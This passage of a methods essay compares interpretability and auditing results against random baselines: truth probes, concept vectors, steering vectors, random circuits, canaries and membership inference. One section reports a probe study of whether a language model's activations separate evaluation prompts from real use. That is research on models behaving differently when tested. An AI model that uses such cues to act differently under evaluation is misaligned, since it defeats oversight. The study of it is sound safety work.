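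Beating random probes also doesn't show what the direction represents, because any property that belongs to exactly one version of each question can satisfy the CCS loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS first removes the most prominent difference between the versions, the wording of "Yes" and "No", and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Roger found that adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, though supervised probes still worked.

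The CCS probes often failed to satisfy the consistency rule they were trained on when tested on new questions. A probe that assigns 0.4 to every statement has a loss of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on test data. Their answers were still correct because p₊ and p₋ were usually in the right order.

### Concept vectors and their t-test

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a way to test whether an image-classification network uses a concept, such as stripes, to recognise a class, such as zebras. Researchers first train a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures by the network's activations at one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

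For each zebra picture x, they then calculate

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v,

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the network's zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so 0.5 means that the concept pushes up as often as down.

Kim and colleagues recognised that random pictures also produce a vector, so they retrained the concept vector many times, typically 500, with the same striped pictures and a new batch of random ones each time. They then used a two-sided t-test, corrected for two tests, to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5.

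Later researchers usually compare the scores with those of random vectors instead. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use 30 vectors for each concept and build random vectors by separating one set of random pictures from another. They compare the average scores of the two groups with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, and require p < 0.01.

Repeated runs are useful because single scores are unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They found that using more random pictures per run makes the vector more stable but often not the score, probably because S(x) is close to zero for some pictures and keeps changing sign. Averaging the score over s runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s.

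The same averaging makes the t-test easy to pass. The t statistic is the average score minus 0.5, divided by the standard error, which is the standard deviation across the s runs divided by √s. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected score doesn't depend on the number of runs when the number of pictures per run is fixed. The t statistic therefore grows with √s, and any concept whose expected score is not exactly 0.5 becomes significant with enough runs.

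Each run uses the same network, zebras and striped pictures, so adding runs only makes the score for those pictures more precise. To estimate how often an arbitrary set of pictures would score as high, we can build random concepts, each a fixed set of random pictures that replaces the striped ones. Suppose the stripes score 0.52 on average, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the expected scores of random concepts vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

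| Runs | t-test p-value for stripes | Random concepts that pass the t-test at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.47 | about 59% |
| 100 | 0.19 | about 77% |
| 500 | 0.003 | about 90% |

With 500 runs, the stripes concept is highly significant, but so are nine in ten random concepts. If we rank it among the random concepts, p is about 0.84, because 84% of them have scores at least 0.02 away from 0.5. Extra runs barely change this p-value.

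Welch's test against random vectors has a similar weakness, because it compares two averages. With 30 vectors on each side, a concept 0.6 standard deviations from the random average would have a p-value of about 0.003 if its own runs varied little. Yet more than half of the individual random vectors would lie at least that far from that average.

### Concepts that should not matter

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured how often such tests give a significant result for a concept that seems irrelevant. In one check, they tested whether texture concepts affect an image classifier's recognition of great white sharks. They compared three tests, using both TCAV's score and their own, RCAV, which takes a sizeable step in the concept's direction instead of relying on the gradient. The table shows the share of results with p < 0.05 before correction for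 multiple tests.

| Test | TCAV's score | RCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Rank among uniformly random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Rank among directions fitted to shuffled concept labels | 60% | 13% |

The percentages fit a total of 15 tests, which is what three textures at five layers would give. On that reading, 13% is two results out of 15, which could easily happen by chance at the 5% level, while 60% is nine. Pfau and colleagues say that the t-test fails because it underestimates how widely the scores of noise vectors vary. Uniformly random directions were easier to beat than directions fitted to shuffled labels. (They are an easy comparison in steering experiments as well.)

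Some of these results may not be false positives. Pfau and colleagues chose sharks because texture seemed irrelevant to recognising them, but nobody knows whether the classifier ignores it. The shuffled-label test's null hypothesis is also only that the texture vector behaves like one fitted to meaningless labels, which may be narrower than its users want. A network can represent stripes clearly without using them to recognise sharks, and the vector for stripes may then differ from noise vectors for reasons unrelated to sharks. Comparing it with vectors for many other real textures would be a stricter test.

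The score is useless at some layers. Nicolson and colleagues point out that if the network is linear after a layer, the gradient at that layer is the same for every picture. Each vector then scores exactly 0 or 1, whether it comes from stripes or from random pictures, and about half of random vectors would get a perfect score.

They also warn that a vector may represent more than its label. If the only red objects in a data set are triangles, for example, a vector for "red" may respond to triangles too. The comparison with random vectors doesn't reveal this, because a vector for red triangles would beat them just as well.

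Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each picture's yes-or-no vote with a graded one, so that pictures with an S(x) near zero count as about one half. They recommend fitting one vector to all the pictures, while Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many smaller runs. Both proposals make scores more repeatable, but neither supplies a null rate. In one version of the graded score, each vote is the probability that the true S(x) is positive. With enough pictures, that probability approaches 1 for any positive value, so a trivial effect can still look certain.

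### Random controls in recent probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tested whether the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct differ between test prompts and real use. Their probe was the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Their preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Control probes drawn from a normal distribution with matching statistics scored 0.517, a classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584, and one based on special characters scored 0.598. They report p < 0.0001 for the probe's advantage.

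Judging whether a probe beats chance depends on the spread of the controls' AUROCs, because random directions average about 0.5 however strongly they separate the prompts. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.8, the opposite direction has 0.2, and the two cancel out in the average. For the same reason, the random probes in CCS would average 50% without flipping. A real probe with an AUROC of 0.8 would be six standard deviations above the controls' average if their standard deviation were 0.05, but only two if it were 0.15. A rank below 0.0001 requires at least 10,000 controls.

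Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers on the same data set they used for this comparison, and drew controls only for that layer. A max-T test would need random directions at every layer. The baselines for length and special characters rule out two simple explanations, though the researchers noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used random controls and then tested whether probes that predict if a model's answer is correct might instead detect whether the model thinks it is correct. Four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answered maths and film questions and then judged whether their own answers were right. Because a model's judgement usually matches the truth, the informative cases are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that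 it endorsed.

Lu fitted one direction to correctness and another to self-judgement on one subject, then tested both on the other. The controls were random directions of the same length and directions fitted to shuffled labels. The real results were above the 95% interval of the control results in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, transfer both ways between the subjects and two kinds of control. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, even though the comparisons share models and data. If individual p-values were corrected with Holm's method, each comparison would need at least 319 control draws to be able to reach significance at the 5% level across all 16 tests.

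The self-judgement direction predicted the models' verdicts in the new subject, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.93, but the correctness direction did worse than chance at picking out correct answers, with AUROCs between 0.17 and 0.44. Even a direction fitted only to correctness labels tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct ones it rejected. These results come from a selected set of questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently, so they don't show how often such a probe would fail in ordinary use.

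Allowing an evaluator to flip the answers, as in CCS, would raise the lowest of these AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.83. The correctness direction would then appear to succeed on the cases where it ranks wrong answers above right ones.

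## Steering vectors and circuits compared with random ones

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, hoping to shift its behaviour in a particular way, for example towards honesty. Any large enough vector disturbs a model, so they need to know how much of the change a random vector would have produced. As with the random probes for truth, the answer depends on how they draw the random vectors.

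In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a steering vector to make Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They compared the vector with three families of random directions. On average, it did significantly better than two of the families but not the third.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds a steering vector from pairs of texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other the opposite. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the second text's activations from the first's. The steering vector is the average of these differences, scaled to length one. Luo and colleagues added it at layer 28, at every position after the prompt. They then used 128 anti-sycophancy items to measure how much the vector increased the model's preference for the non-sycophantic of two answers.

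### Matching the disturbance

Researchers usually give random directions the same length as the real vector. But a model can be much more sensitive to a step in one direction than to an equally long step in another. Luo and colleagues therefore matched the directions on how much they changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. They measured this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. For small steps it is roughly

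½ × c² × vᵀFv,

where v is the direction, c is the strength of the push, and the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. For every direction, they searched for a strength that put the divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the unrelated prompts for this, so the sycophancy scores couldn't influence the strength.

They drew 320 directions from each of three families:

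- uniform directions, for which every angle is equally likely
- principal-component directions, which lie within the eight directions along which the activations vary most
- sign-randomised directions, which they built from the same pairs as the real vector after flipping the sign of each difference at random

The rule for a pass, set before the main run, required the real vector to beat all three families on both its average effect and its effect in the worst cases, each time with p below 0.01 after Holm's correction for three comparisons.

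### One vector, two verdicts

The real vector raised the average score by 4.23.

| Family | 95th percentile of the random effects | Draws that matched or beat 4.23 | Adjusted p | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | Pass |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | Pass |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | Fail |

When no random draw is as good as the real vector, the p-value is 1/321. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, which gives 0.00935. The sign-randomised family has the largest p-value, 5/321 or 0.01558, which the correction leaves unchanged.

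An initial run with 100 draws per family could not have passed. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, which Holm's correction multiplies by three to give about 0.03, above the 0.01 threshold. Luo and colleagues noticed this and increased the number of draws. However, a rule that requires a win against every family doesn't need Holm's correction. If the vector is no better than the draws in one family, it has at most a 1% chance of passing that family's test, and so at most a 1% chance of passing all three. Without the correction, 100 draws would just have sufficed, since 1/101 is 0.0099. The vector fails against the sign-randomised family with or without the correction.

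The average effect failed narrowly, since it would have passed with two exceedances instead of four. If the true rate is 4 in 320, a new set of 320 draws would contain two or fewer exceedances about 24% of the time. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, the average effect would have beaten all three families.

The worst-case test gave a clearer result. Its statistic was the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which is close to the fifth percentile. For the real vector this was −1.50, so on seven items it made the model more sycophantic by at least 1.5. The adjusted p-values were 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. These correspond to 310 of the 320 uniform directions, 139 of the principal-component directions and 84 of the sign-randomised ones doing at least as well as the real vector. Uniform directions probably did well because all their effects, including harmful ones, were generally weaker. Steering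 often backfires on some inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector.

### Positive controls

A failed test means little if no vector could have passed it, so Luo and colleagues later ran four positive controls, with 512 items and 999 draws per family. In each of two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they tested one vector that makes the model continue English text in French and another that makes its text less toxic. Both French vectors passed the full test, including the worst-case part. The detoxifying vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. In Qwen, the French vector raised the score by an average of 12.5, and the 26th-lowest of its 512 effects was still 7.17.

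These controls show that a strong vector can pass, but not that the sycophancy test, which had a quarter as many items, would have detected a moderately good one. Luo and colleagues checked this for the average effect by planting directions whose cosine with the gradient of the sycophancy score was known. In a version of the test with 100 draws per family and a looser threshold, they could detect a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15, and the real vector's cosine was 0.154. They did no such calibration for the worst-case test, so they treat the vector's failure on that test as a lack of evidence for the vector, not as evidence against it.

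### What the random directions share with the real one

Luo and colleagues had saved the random seeds, so they could later rebuild all 960 directions and measure their cosines with the real vector. They had not planned this analysis, but it explains why the families led to different conclusions.

Uniform directions were almost perpendicular to the real vector. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a uniformly random one averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, the formula Nadaf used for random gradients. This layer has 5,120 dimensions, so the expected standard deviation is 0.014, and Luo and colleagues measured the same value. For the principal-component family, the standard deviation was 0.34, and 8% of the draws had a cosine of at least 0.5. For the sign-randomised family, these figures were 0.58 and 25%. The four draws that beat the real vector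 were nearly copies of it, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80.

The effect of a direction rose steeply with its cosine at first and then levelled off:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Draws | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
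| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

Directions with no resemblance to the real vector produced over a quarter of its effect, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in any direction. The direction matters too, because reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90. The best of the 320 uniform draws scored 2.78, but directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector averaged 3.07, so a typical one would also have beaten every uniform draw and received the same p-value as the real vector. Beating uniform directions shows that this vector is much better than directions unrelated to it, but not that it is the right one for sycophancy.

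The table pools three families that differ in other ways besides their cosines, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### Why flipped signs bring the vector back

Luo and colleagues show why random sign flips often don't destroy the real direction. Let u be the real vector scaled to length one, let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i, and let pᵢ be the part of dᵢ that lies along u.

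1. A sign-randomised vector is the average of ±dᵢ over n pairs, so its part along u is the average of ±pᵢ. With independent random signs, this has an average of zero and a standard deviation of rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square.
2. By the same reasoning, the length of the whole sign-randomised vector is about rms(‖d‖)/√n.
3. The cosine with u is the part along u divided by the length. The two √n terms cancel, so the standard deviation of the cosine is about

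A = rms(p) / rms(‖d‖).

If every difference has length 10 and extends 6 along the real vector, A is 0.6. In the sycophancy data, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Squaring A gives 0.37, so 37% of the differences' squared length lay along a single direction out of 5,120. Using more pairs would not help, because n cancels out of the formula. Across 21 combinations of data set and layer, from two related series of Qwen models, A ranged from 0.42 to 0.98, and its correlation with the simulated spread was 0.98.

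The test remains valid despite this overlap. If the labels within each pair are arbitrary, so that either text could equally well have been the positive one, the real vector is exchangeable with the sign-randomised ones, however similar they are. But the overlap does affect what the test can distinguish. If all the differences were identical, for example, every sign-randomised average would be a shorter copy of the real vector or of its opposite. Scaling these copies to the real vector's strength would make about half of them tie with it. The p-value would then be about 0.5, so the test could never detect that the pairs agreed perfectly.

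An ordinary sign-flip test avoids this problem because it compares the sizes of the averages, which shrink when the signs conflict, but here the matching removes that difference in size. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among the pairs' differences is associated with every measure of steering success it used. Such agreement also raises A, so the comparison with sign-randomised directions can lose power for the vectors most likely to work. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

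The test also assumes that the labels are arbitrary under the null hypothesis, which may not hold. In the sycophancy pairs, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". A vector that favoured "No" would have a consistent direction even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy. Random sign flips would break up that pattern too, so even a pass could have reflected a preference for "No" rather than sycophancy. The positive controls depend on a similar assumption, and none of their three passes survived a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10, which in the usual definition allows the odds of a pair's orientation to be 1.1 to 1 instead of even.

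In a different experiment, Luo and colleagues addressed this more directly. They took 64 science facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring the answers. In all four cases, the vectors improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, the vectors also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests, without any need for a comparison with random directions, that they made the models disagree with users in general. The exception was Qwen with one of the scoring methods, but there the number of correct answers when the user was wrong went from 51 out of 64 to 50.

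### The same families in other models

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared a wider range of vectors with similar families of random directions. It covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It tested 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength against 20 random directions from each family, using questions that had not been used to choose the combinations. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of uniform directions of the same length in 105 of the 109 combinations, of uniform directions matched on KL divergence in 92, and of sign-randomised directions in 79. For Llama 3.1, it exceeded that percentile of sign-randomised directions in only 17 of 32 combinations.

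With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile usually falls between the best and second-best random result. A vector no better than the draws would exceed it between 5% and 10% of the time, not 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these counts as descriptive and gives more weight to averages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real vectors changed behaviour by an average of 0.124, while every random family averaged close to zero. For sign-randomised directions, however, an average near zero is uninformative because opposite draws cancel out, as they do with random probes.

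Some steering vectors don't clearly beat even directions drawn uniformly at random. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared each vector with 20 random ones of the same strength. For one model, CheXOne, the effects of all three kinds of steering vector fell within or near the range of the random ones. When the cut-off for a diagnosis stayed fixed, random vectors alone could greatly change the accuracy measure, presumably because they pushed many scores across the cut-off together.

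### Random circuits

Circuits raise the same problem of overlap. Researchers treat a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit is a subset of these edges that supposedly carries out a task.

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to replace the activations on edges outside the circuit, often with activations from an altered prompt. Given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", a model should continue with a number above 73. The altered prompt has 1901 instead of 1973, so the replaced edges carry no information about 73. The circuit is faithful if it still gives the same answer as the whole model.

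One well-known circuit had a published faithfulness score of 0.2, but there was no way to tell how good that was. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied a comparison. They built random circuits by taking random walks through the network from input to output and adding the edges they crossed until the circuit reached a chosen size. They then compared the candidate with 100 of these circuits in two tests:

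- Sufficiency: the candidate alone reproduces the model's behaviour better than a random circuit alone does.
- Partial necessity: removing the candidate damages the model's behaviour more than removing a random circuit does.

Shi and colleagues test whether the candidate circuit beats at least a fraction q* of all random circuits, rather than whether it is just another random circuit. They draw random circuits, count how many the candidate beats, and compare that count with a binomial distribution whose success probability is q*. The binomial distribution applies because the draws are independent.

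They set q* to 0.9. The table shows how the choice changes the difficulty at the 5% level.

| q* | Wins needed against 100 random circuits | Fewest random circuits that allow a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 87 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 99 | 59 |
| 0.99 | Impossible | 299 |

The test is easiest for the candidate circuit to pass when the random circuits are the same size as the candidate, because they will rarely contain the right edges. Larger random circuits include more of the candidate's edges, up to the full model, which includes all of them. A random circuit that contains the whole candidate should perform about as well as the candidate does.

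The number of edges in the candidate affects how quickly the test gets harder. Suppose each edge had an independent 90% chance of being in the random circuit. A candidate with 10 edges would be completely included 35% of the time, but one with 100 edges only about once in 38,000 draws. Beating random circuits that cover 90% of the model is therefore less impressive for a large candidate. Shi and colleagues plot the probability of complete inclusion beside their results. If a candidate is solely responsible for the model's performance on a task, a random circuit should match it about as often as the random circuit contains all of its edges. Like the distribution of cosines in SteerCheck, this plot is meant to show how much of the real object is still present in its random substitutes.

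### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two artificial circuits, made by compiling programs into a network, and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. For example, the model adds "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The indirect-object circuit identifies who received something in a sentence about two people. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation, and the greater-than circuit handles years, as in the example above.

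They also ran three stricter tests that don't use random circuits of a chosen size. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. Independence requires the model's performance without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than most edges from randomly added paths.

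| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits of this size | More damaging to remove than random edges outside it | More damaging to remove than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 30% of the model | Yes | No |
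| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Yes | Yes |

The docstring circuit shows how the verdict can change with the reference family. Removing it does significantly more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it, but not when the random edges can come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself. (Its minimality is unclear because the main results list it as minimal, while the appendix reports that less than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.)

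The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat very large random circuits, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Beating random circuits therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only the edges it needs.

In the removal test, removing the whole model did less damage than removing either of these two circuits alone. This happened when the researchers replaced the removed edges with values from an altered prompt, but not when they set them to zero. Removing only the circuit may do more damage because it leaves in place some components that push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to establish a circuit's quality.

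Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal, and they did not measure how often it would miss one. Their permutation test of independence computes the p-value as a plain fraction of shuffles, without adding one to both counts as Phipson and Smyth recommend, and gives the greater-than circuit a p-value of 0.000. The omission matters little for that circuit because it clearly depends on the rest of the model.

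### Later uses of the test

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, applied the sufficiency test to circuits found by an algorithm. They lowered q* to 0.8 and increased the size of the random circuits. The algorithm's circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks passed against random circuits covering up to about 60% of the model, and those for the docstring task passed against random circuits covering up to 80%. The indirect-object circuit covered only 0.4% of the model.

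The paper describes its circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but q* = 0.8 refers to how often a circuit is more faithful than a random one, not by how much. The paper also reports repeating the sampling only ten times. If this means ten random circuits at each size, the test could not reach the 5% level, because a circuit with a true win rate of 80% would beat all ten with 11% probability.

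Most later studies use random circuits more informally, as a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that random edges recovered almost none of the behaviour of models that grade other models' answers. But in *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a circuit that scored 0.2 there would be no better than chance.

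In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a discovery algorithm repeatedly on five models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varying how common the tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits from the same model often contained different edges, but the differences mattered little in practice. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As with the twenty perpendicular truth directions, a circuit that beats every random one may not be the only one that works.

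They also found that how a circuit is run can change its score drastically. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, which adds many edges that the algorithm never selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A random circuit has to run under the same rule as the candidate, or the extra edges could account for the difference between their scores.

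Faithfulness may also be the wrong measure for ranking circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found that the more faithful circuit sometimes performed worse on held-out data. Drawing more random circuits would make the rank more precise but would not correct this mismatch between faithfulness and held-out performance.

Random circuits are also easy to beat because nobody has optimised them. A discovery algorithm searches many edges for a set that scores well, and Hsu and colleagues then tested the most faithful circuits they found. A stricter reference family would consist of circuits found by repeating the search on a scrambled version of the task, just as sign-randomised directions come from repeating the construction of a steering vector. These circuits might share many edges with the real one, so researchers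 would need to report the overlap to show what the test could distinguish.

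## Detecting training data and model copies when chance is known by design

A publisher that suspects language models train on its articles can make a random draw before the articles go online. That draw supplies the null distribution, as the random order of the cups did in Fisher's tea experiment. This puts the publisher in a better position than circuit researchers, who have no such draw and have to choose what to compare a circuit with.

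### Canaries

Suppose a publisher lists 1,000 random strings, picks one uniformly at random and hides it in the code of a web page. Readers won't notice it, but a program that collects training data will probably copy it. When a developer releases a new model, the publisher calculates the probability the model assigns to each string and ranks the strings by it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of test and called the planted strings canaries.

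If the model never trained on the page, its ranking of the strings is independent of the publisher's draw. At most k of the N strings can rank in the top k, so a fair draw picks one of them with probability at most k/N. A publisher who accuses whenever the canary ranks in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore has at most a 1% chance of wrongly accusing such a model. Because the draw is fair, this limit holds even if the model assigns some strings far higher probability than others, just as randomization protected Fisher's experiment from differences between the cups.

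Carlini and colleagues convert the rank to exposure, defined as log₂ N − log₂ rank. Since rank/N is the p-value, exposure equals −log₂ p.

| Rank among 1,000 strings | p-value | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 7.16 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that canaries the model never saw have a median exposure of 1 and an average of about 1.44. The average is higher because the logarithm gives much higher exposures to the few canaries that rank near the top by chance. A quarter of unseen canaries have an exposure of 2 or more. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out. A canary that ranks first has an exposure of 9.97 among 1,000 strings and 29.9 among a billion.

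In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained a small network on financial news to which they had added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The trained network gave this sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with any other nine-digit number, and about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed in a single digit. Ranking first among a billion candidates gives a p-value of one in a billion. Ranking them all takes a lot of computation, but a publisher can draw 999 alternatives at random and use the usual formula with the added one, which can give a p-value as low as 0.001.

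Several canaries together can give strong evidence even if none ranks near the top. If a model was trained on none of them, the ranks of separately drawn canaries are independent. With 20 canaries, an average exposure just above 2 is enough for p < 0.05, although a single canary with an exposure of 2 has a p-value of 0.25. The publisher has to count every canary it planted and fix the list of alternatives before testing. Otherwise it could fill the list with strings to which models assign low probability.

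### Text that is already published

To test text without a canary, researchers use membership inference attacks, which try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Many attacks start from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. A low loss suggests that the model trained on the text, but models also predict plain, conventional prose well. To show that training lowered the loss, researchers need to know what the loss would have been without it.

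Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the developer can estimate a membership inference attack's false positive rate for a large commercial model. This rate is the probability that the attack flags a text when the developer has trained the same model without it. Estimating it would take many expensive training runs on data that the developer keeps secret.

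Researchers usually keep the model fixed and run the attack on other texts, which measures a different false positive rate. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without the text has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability depending on randomness in training, and always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but the true rate for the text in question is 50%.

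Ranking the text among alternatives solves this problem if a random draw picked it from among them, as with canaries. For an ordinary article there was no draw, and Zhang and colleagues find faults in each kind of substitute:

- Articles published after the model's training cut-off are probably unseen, but they discuss later events.
- Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but they test only the most recent data. The developer may have collected that source a year earlier, or added data after the official cut-off.
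- Unpublished drafts of the same article tend to be less finished than the published version.

Even with a fair draw, the test can fail if the text becomes well known. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on web data with every excerpt from the books removed. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The test therefore requires that the result of the draw reach the model only through the document in question, as it would with a hidden string that nobody reads.

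Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark. A secret random seed divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the published text uses green words unusually often. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to use more green words. The other is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. They estimate the false positive rate for this as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate depends on judgment rather than on the test's design, because someone has to decide which continuations are plausible and assume that they are about equally likely. For a passage of several sentences, though, there are so many alternatives that these choices hardly matter.

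### Classifiers that never query the model

Many published attacks seemed to work well on standard data sets. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested whether blind classifiers, which don't use the trained model, could tell members (texts used in training) from non-members in eight of these sets. The classifiers used only clues in the text, such as dates or single words.

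| Data set | Measure | Best reported attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
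| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, which beat the best attack. On the first arXiv set, the classifier labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

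The blind classifiers won by a wide margin on only half the sets. On BookMIA, their AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's, when no author appeared in both the training and test data. Most of the classifiers also learned from labelled members and non-members, which a real accuser wouldn't have. But a blind classifier can cast doubt on an attack without beating it. If a classifier that doesn't use the model has an AUROC of 0.8, an attack's AUROC of 0.8 may come entirely from differences between the member and non-member texts. Shuffling the membership labels wouldn't reveal this, because it also breaks the link between membership and date.

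Later work has tried to provide error guarantees. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can be added to existing attacks to limit the average share of accusations that are wrong. Such guarantees generally require known non-members that are comparable to the unknown ones, which Zhang and colleagues say an accuser lacks.

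### The order of a benchmark

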